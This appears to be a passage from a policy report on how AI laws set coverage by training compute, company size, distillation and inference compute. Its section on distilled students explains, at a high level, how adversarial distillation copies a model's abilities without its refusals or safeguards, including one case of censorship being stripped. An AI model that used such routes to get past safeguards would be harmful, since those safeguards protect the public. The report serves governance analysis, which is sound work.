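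Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add the example of o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10^26 line in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. A law that covered OpenAI as a company would have covered o1-mini too.

A duty on the company can address dangers that duties attached to individual models miss. For example, a developer might have a highly capable autonomous agent from which it has removed dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that still has that knowledge. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the two together may not be. A developer could also run hundreds of small models in parallel, or let a foreign government steal a training method that makes powerful models cheap to build.

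Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. American law regulates many financial firms as whole companies, because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates medicines product by product, because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. Frontier AI is closer to banking in this respect. Regulating the company also avoids arguments about when a modified model becomes a new one, a question the European Commission needed a one-third rule and a fallback to settle. A company could instead report at regular intervals on new capabilities in anything it trains, stores or deploys.

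Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They prefer this to a capability test partly because such a test would give companies a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

A spending test is also hard to apply in some cases. If a company buys $1.5 billion of chips and spreads the cost over five years in its accounts, its spending this year is either $1.5 billion or $300 million, depending on the method, and only the first figure passes the threshold. Legislators would have to choose a method, but accountants have much more practice with such questions than anyone has with counting the compute used to produce synthetic data. A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the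 threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that the tactic would be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier.

Size can be measured in users as well as money. A draft statute by Ball contains a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year and added up across affiliated companies.

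### How state laws combine size and compute

California's SB 53 applies a compute test first and a revenue test second. A company that trains, or begins to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If it also has annual revenue above $500 million, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a safety framework. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 combine compute and developer size in the same way. The revenue test therefore adds duties only for companies already above the compute line. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties as a frontier developer in any of the three states.

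Even when a company qualifies, these laws don't cover its smaller models. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators met opponents' concerns about SB 53 by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute line. The second change removed the main advantage that Ball and Ramakrishnan claim for entity-based regulation. A large developer has to publish reports on its biggest models but can release a smaller one without a report, even if the smaller one is more dangerous.

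Federal proposals differ in where they put the size test. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft Great American AI Act would make revenue part of the definition of a frontier developer, so a small company that trained a model above 10^26 would have no duties as a frontier developer. *The FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July 2026, defines a frontier developer by the model it has trained and keeps the line at 10^26.

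Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a compromise in which training one model with more than 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the law, including its smaller models. The law would still use a compute line to determine which companies it covers, so a developer that reached the frontier with efficient models could escape it altogether.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. It would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

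- it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

These developers would hire independent evaluators and test for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The compute line is a tenth of the one in the state laws. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December that the company had called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. As part of his argument for the lower line, he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train.

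Anthropic's framework would require more for smaller models than the state laws do, but through only one of its duties. A covered developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering all the models it serves to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. The more detailed system card, which describes one model's tests and limitations, would be required only for a "covered model". So a small model would appear in the developer's risk report, but probably without its own published test results.

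In October, Anthropic gave some congressional offices a draft bill based on the framework. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, called it a translation of the framework into legislative language, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

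A bill can cover more models than its rival and still give the government less power over each of them. Advocates of stricter regulation mostly attacked parts of the bill other than its compute line. Cimino's four main criticisms were about the override of state law, the high bar for blocking a model, the definition of a catastrophe, and whether the bill reflected that summer's incidents. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reports that Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad" and that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some key ways.

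### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked the compute line. In a post on 17 October, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he granted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but argued that, as written, "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued on 30 November that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models, and that rich laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small developers can.

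This is a strong objection to a compute line alone. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which many start-ups can already afford, and the price is falling. But Anthropic's framework also has a size test. A start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $40 million a year and spends $150 million on research is over the compute line, but it would have no duties until its AI revenue grew more than twelvefold or its research spending nearly sevenfold. The size test also answers the point about compliance costs, because only large companies would pay them. Sacks's argument, as EconoTimes reports it, doesn't address the revenue and spending tests.

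His word "eventually" is harder to dismiss. If the start-up's revenue tripled every year, it would pass $500 million in about 2.3 years. By then few people would call it a start-up, but it might still be far behind the frontier. An established software company could also qualify if it trained one model above 10^25 and earned $500 million from products with AI features. That depends on what counts as revenue from AI, which the framework doesn't define. As compute gets cheaper, the 10^25 condition will exclude fewer of these companies. Adjusting the revenue figure for inflation won't make up for that if the AI industry grows much faster than prices. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, which would allow it to raise the amounts.

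The size test therefore answers the objection about start-ups, as long as the final bill keeps it. It doesn't fully answer the broader claim about Silicon Valley, because it may eventually cover many large companies that are not at the frontier.

All the parties have interests here. Sacks invests in technology companies. He has accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that favour it, as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (2025) reported. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could benefit everyone. Anthropic would have to obey its own proposal, and McCandlish expects the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes it trains models more efficiently. But the company can afford the compliance work, would gain from replacing several state laws with one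 federal law, and was preparing to go public in November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Ball wrote the Carnegie paper before he joined the White House science office. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a later Carnegie report, lists his current employer as OpenAI, which any of these size tests would cover.

### What a lower line fixes

Lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP corrects a line set too high. The lower line covers the first section's conventional model, which was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and which the state laws miss. At the rate of algorithmic progress given there, the change offsets about two and a half years of progress.

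The lower line also catches some models whose capability comes from something other than pretraining. If a developer pretrains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and then makes it dangerous with a stage of reinforcement learning that uses little compute, the lower line flags the model, though it would have done so without that stage. It does not catch a distilled student whose full European count is 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or capability that comes from heavy inference.

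Normally, a lower line also brings in many harmless models. On the projections for the end of 2028, the change would roughly double the number of models above the line. A company-size test reduces this burden by exempting small companies' models. The same reasoning supports setting the line well below 10^25 for large developers, or having no line for them, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law. A company that already has a safety team and an outside evaluator can add a small model to its reports with fairly little extra work.

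### Four developers

The table applies the three main versions of this view to four hypothetical developers.

| Developer | California SB 53 | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory releasing a distilled model of 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Model not covered | Covered, with the company's other general-purpose work | In the six-monthly risk report; probably no system card |
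| Small firm adding 10^23 FLOP to an open-weight base of 3.3 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| University building a biological design tool | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreign laboratory with little local revenue | Covered only if it trains a model above 10^26 | Covered if it spends over $1 billion a year | Covered if it spends over $1 billion a year and trains models above 10^25 |

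Entity-based regulation works most clearly for the large laboratory, because the law applies to the company and regulators don't have to detect anything unusual about the model. California's law does not cover the student model, and New York's legislators dropped the clause on distillation that might have covered it. Anthropic's risk report would include the student if the laboratory sold access to it. The framework is less clear about a model that the laboratory only publishes for download, since other people would then serve it.

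The exemption that protects start-ups is also why the rule misses the small firm. The firm's extra training could make the base model much better at writing malicious software, and the firm's size doesn't indicate how much harm the result could do. Lowering the compute line, even to 10^23, wouldn't help, because Anthropic's framework also requires a developer to meet the size test. At any given compute line, adding a size test can only remove developers from coverage.

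Many large universities take in more than $500 million a year, so a test of total revenue alone would cover them. But every version has another condition that excludes the university's tool. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require that the model be trained on broad data and designed for general use. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only spending on general-purpose AI, not narrow systems. Anthropic counts revenue from AI, and its 10^25 compute line is a hundred thousand times the compute that trained AlphaFold. A law could cover every university with a biology model, but it would be selecting by research subject, which can't be determined from company size or compute.

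The choice of measure matters for foreign laboratories. A company that gives its models away may have a huge number of users and little revenue. The Chinese company DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first funding round, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026), enough to spend $1 billion a year for seven years without earning anything. A spending test could cover such a company even if a revenue test did not, and Ball's threshold of 25 million American users might also cover it. The regulator would still need reliable accounts from abroad and a way to enforce its decisions against a company with no local staff or assets. To be covered by Anthropic's framework, a laboratory must also train models using more than 10^25 FLOP, a level DeepSeek-V3's pretraining did not reach.

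### Who makes the dangerous small models

How much entity-based regulation adds depends on who builds the systems that a compute line misses. Take the earlier example with an even mix of kinds, in which the line alone caught 47.5% of dangerous models. Assume that large developers built all the models it caught, and that a share s of the remaining 52.5% also comes from large developers. If the law covers everything those companies make, it reaches

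0.475 + 0.525 × s

of all dangerous models. With s at 60%, that is 79%. With s at 10%, it is about 53%, barely better than the compute line. The share is probably highest when a capability is new and only a few companies can produce it, and it falls as the methods spread.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, entity-based regulation would still be necessary for the leading companies but might not be adequate. They admit they have no very good answer for the rest. A second set of rules could cover the developers of one risky kind of system, if there were few enough of them to list. Governments could also restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan fear this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about investing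 heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly using frontier models, because such defences work no matter who built the attacker's model.

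## Does a distilled model's risk follow its teacher's compute?

A small firm that trains its model on answers from a larger company's model can escape both the compute threshold and the company-size tests. One remedy would be to add some of the teacher's training compute to the student's count. That makes sense if students become more dangerous as their teachers' compute grows. They do, but only loosely, because a student's abilities depend on how good the teacher is, what material it produced and how much of that material the student can learn. The student may also lack the safeguards that made the teacher refuse dangerous requests.

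### Learning from probabilities and from text

At each position in a text, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Distillation on output probabilities replaces the single right answer with the teacher's whole list of probabilities:

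loss = −τ² × sum over all tokens a of p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and τ is a setting called the temperature. A temperature above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. With τ = 1 and natural logarithms, the loss is

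−(0.90 × ln 0.60 + 0.08 × ln 0.30 + 0.02 × ln 0.10) ≈ 0.60

The distillation loss is lowest, at about 0.38, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student therefore learns that Canberra is right and that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne. It would not have learned the comparison between the two mistakes from the correct token alone.

This method requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model rarely give in full. The alternative is to train the student on text the teacher has written, using the ordinary loss, as if a person had written it. If the teacher completed the sentence a hundred times, about 90 copies would name Canberra and 8 would name Sydney, so enough text contains much the same information as the probabilities. Anyone with an account can collect this text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the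 industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, which the teacher's developer has not agreed to.

### Why a student needs less compute

A student model can learn skills from its teacher's text that the teacher needed a lot of compute to acquire. During reinforcement learning, a model may fail at a problem hundreds of times before it finds a method that works. The student can train on the working solution and skip the failures. This shortcut has become more valuable as developers have shifted compute toward reinforcement learning. American developers now devote more than half of their computing resources to techniques related to it, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

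The most careful measurements of the saving concern distillation on probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that they could predict a student's loss to within about 1% from three quantities:

L_S = f(N_S, D_S, L_T)

N_S is the number of parameters in the student, D_S is the number of tokens it learns from, and L_T is the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T. Two teachers that predict text equally well are therefore interchangeable, even if one took a hundred times as much compute to train.

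A better teacher does not always produce a better student. As Busbridge and colleagues improved the teacher, the student improved at first but eventually got worse because it could no longer imitate the teacher. They call this the capacity gap. In some runs, the student outperformed its teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues also found limits to how much compute distillation can save. A student beats a conventionally trained model of the same size only up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the student's size. When they included the teacher's training in the total, conventional training always produced a better model for the same compute. Counting only the student's compute therefore understates the capability of many students, but adding all of the teacher's training overstates it.

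These experiments measured prediction error on English web text. They are good evidence about general ability, but they don't show how well a specific skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, transfers to a student model trained on a few hundred thousand of its teacher's written answers.

### What a student fails to inherit

There is no particular reason to expect a student to learn behaviour, such as refusing requests, that its training examples don't show. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student can learn a frontier model's abilities without its safeguards, and then help with cyberattacks that the teacher would refuse to assist. It adds that filtering out dangerous answers may not prevent this, because a student trained on many harmless coding answers may learn skills that also work in an attack.

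In one small example, an American company called CTGT trained a student on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, expecting it to inherit some of the teacher's reluctance to discuss subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the student said there was evidence of internment. The student acquired the teacher's ability without its censorship. Censorship differs from a safeguard against making weapons, but both are tendencies to refuse that a developer adds to a capable model.

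Abilities outside the taught tasks can also suffer. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, researchers fine-tuned a student on examples labelled Mode A or Mode B. The student lost ability only when its instructions contained the Mode B label. The researchers think it had learned shortcuts that suited the Mode B examples and hurt its performance, but had kept its general abilities. A regulator who tested such a student in only one mode could badly underestimate its abilities.

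In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House said that unauthorised distillation produces models that match the original only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), who quotes the memorandum in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, thinks this was true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, and cites the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. But a strong result from one model doesn't show how much of its skill came from a teacher, since its developer also trained it in other ways.

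OpenAI directly tested whether hacking skills transfer from a teacher model to a student. It trained copies of one student on a teacher's work in coding and defensive security. Some copies saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and others saw only the final answers, tool use and reasoning summaries that a normal user sees. After fine-tuning, the copies that saw the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. But OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) notes that after further training they stayed ahead only at the largest inference budget tested and fell behind at smaller ones. Hiding the reasoning may therefore protect less than the first comparison suggests. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the subject, because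 a good student model can compete with the model it was trained on.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

In the best-known demonstration, DeepSeek released several much smaller models alongside its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It had fine-tuned them on about 800,000 examples generated by its strongest model. The Hindustan Times reports that one small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

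The compute behind such a student has three parts. Assume a base model with 7 billion parameters, pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, which is roughly the scale of one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek used. Assume also that each of the 800,000 examples is 5,000 tokens long, for a total of 4 billion tokens, and that the student trains on them once. The teacher, R1, has 37 billion active parameters because DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3.

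- pretraining the base model: 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP
- writing the examples: 2 × (37 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP
- fine-tuning the student: 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP

Writing the examples and fine-tuning on them add about 0.06% to the base model's training compute. If the average example was 20,000 tokens long, they add 0.25%. If DeepSeek generated ten examples for every one it kept, at the original length, they add about 0.4%. An addition this small can move a model across a threshold only if the model was already just below it. It is also far below one third of the original compute, which the European Commission uses as the mark of a significant modification, so a company that made the same student from someone else's base model would probably not become its provider under that test.

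Adding the teacher's pretraining, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, brings the total to 4.1 × 10^24. R1's reinforcement learning would add more. Even if a rule had counted all of this compute toward the student, the student would probably have stayed below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because the teacher was below it too. Counting a teacher's compute helps only when the teacher was heavily trained.

### How much distillation helps developers who trail

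Most estimates of distillation's value in 2026 concern Chinese developers learning from American models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. It is harder to estimate how large the gap would have been without distillation.

The think tank IFP has tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves, using a method explained in the newsletter ChinaTalk. IFP estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, partly from the DeepSeek-R1 experiments, that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. If a lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, half the lead corresponds to a ratio of 4, the square root of 16, so distillation is equivalent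 to about a fourfold increase in compute. A developer with distilled data could then match a conventional 10^25 FLOP model with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The result agrees well with Epoch's seven months, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears because smuggled chips, published research and stolen secrets could also have narrowed the gap. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting" for everything a follower gains from the leader, including cheaper second-hand training data, and suspects the total is somewhat more than 6.5 months. The Hindustan Times reports that researchers put the current gap at three to six months, and that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates it could almost double without distillation.

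*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distillation matters less than this. It says developers mostly use a teacher's text to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains in ability. It adds that Chinese companies could hire experts to write similar material, but use models because they are cheaper and less trouble. If that is right, losing access to a teacher would do more to raise a company's costs than to weaken its models. This doesn't show that distilled models are harmless, though, because a student with a good start still needs less training of its own.

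The amount of copying has grown quickly. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts a February 2026 disclosure in which Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges with its models to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. By September, Anthropic had reported that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Interconnects adds that a teacher's value changes over time. Claude was a particularly good teacher of tool use in early 2026, but that advantage would shrink as other models learned the same skills.

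Recent restrictions may provide better evidence. Anthropic claims that its new defences cut the data that distillers harvest by 90–99%, but concedes that attackers will find ways around them. If distillation narrows the gap by six months, the gap should widen over the next few generations of models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the gap could reach nine months, but the United States had tightened access to rented chips at about the same time, so the two effects will be hard to separate. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would stop using distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result.

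### Four ways to charge for a teacher

Busbridge and colleagues give a formula for the cost of distillation that also works as a menu of legal rules. Using the simple estimate of 2N operations per token for running a model, it becomes

total = 6 N_S D_S + g × 2 N_T D_S + t × 6 N_T D_T

The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute the teacher uses to produce the student's data, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher on D_T tokens. The factors g and t, each between 0 and 1, set how much of the teacher's compute to include. Busbridge and colleagues use them to plan budgets. For example, a developer that already owns a teacher sets t to 0. A legislator would have to choose values for both factors.

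Suppose a hypothetical teacher with 500 billion active parameters took just over 10^26 FLOP to train, and its student's own training took 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher generates 200 billion tokens for the student, that takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^11) = 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

| What the student's count includes | Total | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the teacher | 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
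| Generation of the training data | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| Generation and 10% of the teacher's training | 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Generation and all of the teacher's training | 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes |

The European guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The table shows that counting generation makes little difference. The teacher would have to generate about nine trillion tokens to push this student over the European threshold. Anthropic reported 180 million messages, shared by five companies. Even if each message had 5,000 tokens and came from a teacher of this size, generating all of them would have taken only about 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

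New York once had a rule that covered some distilled models because of their teachers. The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and to models distilled from them. Distillation under the act meant using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, according to National Law Review. The clause applied only if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. At the chip price that Heim and Koessler assumed, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The hypothetical student would have cost about $700,000, so the clause would not have covered it.

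On 27 March 2026, the governor signed the amendment that dropped this clause, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). When the act takes effect in January 2027, New York, like California and Illinois, will not count the teacher's compute toward the student's total.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies, neither of which requires adding up the teacher's operations. One would cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, whatever the student's own compute. For the hypothetical pair, this gives the same result as counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. They want it to apply even if the developer never released the teacher, because a company could otherwise train a large model in secret and sell only its small student.

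Their other remedy would lower the threshold for distilled models tenfold, to 10^24 FLOP in Europe and 10^25 in the United States. The student would exceed the European threshold if its count included generation and exactly meet it otherwise, but would stay below the American threshold. The factor of ten comes from a rough reading of the evidence. Pistillo and Villalobos cite students that were 7.5 times smaller than their teachers, one that needed 50 times less compute, and an experiment in which distillation cut compute by 60%, or a factor of 2.5. They also treat a model with a tenth of the parameters as if it had taken a tenth of the compute, although compute depends equally on the number of tokens. The fourfold gain implied by IFP's estimate is within their range and suggests that a tenfold reduction would be fairly cautious.

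### Testing the rules on difficult cases

A company might use the hypothetical teacher to train a 100-million-parameter model that sorts customers' emails. Training it on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting all of the teacher's training compute would put this model above 10^26 FLOP, in the same class as the teacher, and Pistillo and Villalobos's teacher-based remedy would cover it too. Because of the capacity gap, a model this small is very unlikely to be able to do anything the teacher's safety tests were meant to detect. Tiny students like this could also outnumber large models by thousands to one. A minimum size avoids the problem, as New York's $5 million minimum did, but one high enough to exclude most harmless students will also exclude some dangerous ones. Counting only the compute used for generation also avoids the problem. So does lowering the threshold tenfold, since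 the email model would still be far below it.

If a student has three teachers that each took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, counting all of their compute toward the student's total puts it above 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the American threshold although none of the teachers is. The teachers' knowledge probably overlaps heavily, so the sum overstates what the student could learn from them. Counting only the largest teacher would be more sensible, but it could understate what the student learned if it learned chemistry from one teacher and programming from another. The teacher-based remedy applies the threshold to each teacher separately, so it would cover this student in Europe but not in the United States.

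Counting a share of the teacher's compute toward the student's total requires a way to set that share. One option is to divide the teacher's training compute among its users in proportion to the tokens each receives. If a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP generates 200 trillion tokens in its lifetime, a student trained on 200 billion of them is assigned 0.1% of the compute, or 10^23 FLOP. If the developer keeps the teacher private and uses it only to train this student, the student is assigned the full 10^26. The student learns the same things in both cases, but its total changes with how much other people use the teacher. A fixed share, such as 10%, would avoid this, but no measurement supports 10% over 3% or 30%, and the right figure would vary with the student's size and the skill in question.

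Any rule that adds part of the teacher's training compute to the student's total also requires a figure that a firm buying the teacher's answers seldom has. The teacher-based remedy requires only knowing whether the teacher's compute exceeded the threshold. A regulator that already supervises the teacher knows this and could publish it without revealing the exact figure.

To take a teacher's compute into account, a regulator must first know that the model had a teacher. Developers who distil without permission have reason to hide it, and some get the teacher's outputs without dealing with its owner. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes foreign developers buying logs of users' conversations with American models, and ChinaTalk reports that some services that resell access to Claude also sell their users' prompts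 and answers. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, which is evidence of distillation but not proof, since any model trained on enough recent web text might do the same.

The web now contains many articles, code and answers written by language models, so almost every new model is trained on a little of earlier models' output. Counting all of a teacher's training compute toward its student's total would therefore put nearly every model trained on the recent web above 10^26 FLOP, including the smallest. The Commission's guidelines avoid this by excluding the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. However, a developer that uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate private data can then remove that compute from its total by publishing the data.

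Students can also become teachers. Suppose that model A took 10^26 FLOP to train, B learned from A, and C learned from B, with 10^24 FLOP of training each for B and C. Ignoring the small amount of compute used to generate the teachers' outputs, adding 10% of each teacher's total to its student's gives B 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and C 2.1 × 10^24, so C is below the European threshold. Adding each teacher's full total gives C 1.02 × 10^26. Under the teacher-based remedy, B is covered because of A, but C is not, because its teacher used only 10^24 FLOP. A law could cover every student of a covered model, but regulators would then have to track each family of models indefinitely.

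None of these totals tracks what C can do. Busbridge and colleagues' results imply that if B predicts text nearly as well as A, it is nearly as good a teacher, so C may lose very little by learning from B instead of A. Chains like this may already exist. The South China Morning Post, as cited by Tom's Hardware, claims that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of training on Claude. If both claims are right, Inkling may have learned something from Claude indirectly, through Kimi, and Thinking Machines could not tell how much without knowing what Kimi was trained on.

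## How far can inference compute replace training compute?

A developer with no stronger model to copy can still improve a modest model's results by running it for longer. Published estimates suggest that extra inference compute can replace a tenfold to hundredfold increase in training compute on many tasks, and more in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. This inference compute doesn't count toward the training total, and someone other than the developer often pays for it.

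### Ways of spending more

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer, so it can break a problem into steps and correct its mistakes. Ten times as much reasoning takes at least ten times as much compute. For very long texts, compute grows faster than length because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Models usually learn to use long reasoning well through reinforcement learning.

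A user can also pay for repeated attempts at the same problem, or for a tree search, in which software starts several lines of reasoning, drops the weak ones and extends the promising ones. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) report in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* that such branching helps most with hard tasks and weaker models, while a single line of reasoning tends to do better on easier tasks. A model below a training-compute threshold is more likely to be one of these weaker models.

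Several copies of a model can also work as agents that divide up a task and exchange results. Because the agents respond to one another, the formula for independent attempts doesn't describe how much they improve performance.

### Why it matters whether answers can be checked

As in the earlier hacking example, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, each with probability p of succeeding, is

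1 − (1 − p)^k

Even if each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of success, 3,000 attempts will include at least one success 95% of the time. The user benefits only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt. In programming, a set of tests can do this, and someone breaking into a computer can see whether an attempt worked.

The formula also assumes that p is above zero. A model that misunderstands a problem may repeat the same mistake every time, in which case more attempts don't help. Differences in p across tasks can also make progress appear to stop. Suppose that p is 10% for half the tasks and 0.01% for the other half. After 100 attempts per task, the model has solved nearly all of the first half and about 1% of the second, for a score of about 50%. After 10,000 attempts, the score is about 82%. A tester who stopped at a few hundred attempts would have seen a plateau near 50%.

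Without a reliable check, more attempts can stop helping altogether. One common method is to take the most frequent answer. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a larger number of votes only makes the wrong answer more certain to win. An imperfect checker has a similar limit. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

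p ÷ (p + f × (1 − p))

With p at 1% and f at 5%, 17% of accepted answers are correct. Further attempts produce more accepted answers, but five out of six are still wrong. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report the same pattern in experiments. With a perfect checker, failures keep falling as attempts increase, while gains from voting, or from having another model score the answers, tend to level off.

Repeated attempts should therefore help someone writing malicious software much more than someone designing a pathogen, who would need a laboratory to find out which designs work.

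### Estimates of the exchange rate

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) made the first broad estimate in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI. They studied techniques that shift compute in either direction, such as pruning a model so that it needs less compute to run, or having it reason step by step. They estimated that a developer could cut training compute by about one order of magnitude by increasing inference compute by one to two orders. In a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, they cautioned that techniques and subjects vary too much for a precise general figure.

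Pistillo and Villalobos later gave higher figures for how much training compute inference can replace. On general tasks, they say two to three extra orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace about two of training compute, after which gains usually level off. In mathematics and coding, five to six extra orders can replace three to four. On one mathematics benchmark they cite, making ten times as many attempts improved the score as much as using five times the training compute.

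These estimates are based mostly on models built before developers began training models to reason at length. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more recent estimate. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it as a fellow of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though it doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. The team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so it matters to them whether a model trained with less compute could catch up by using more inference compute.

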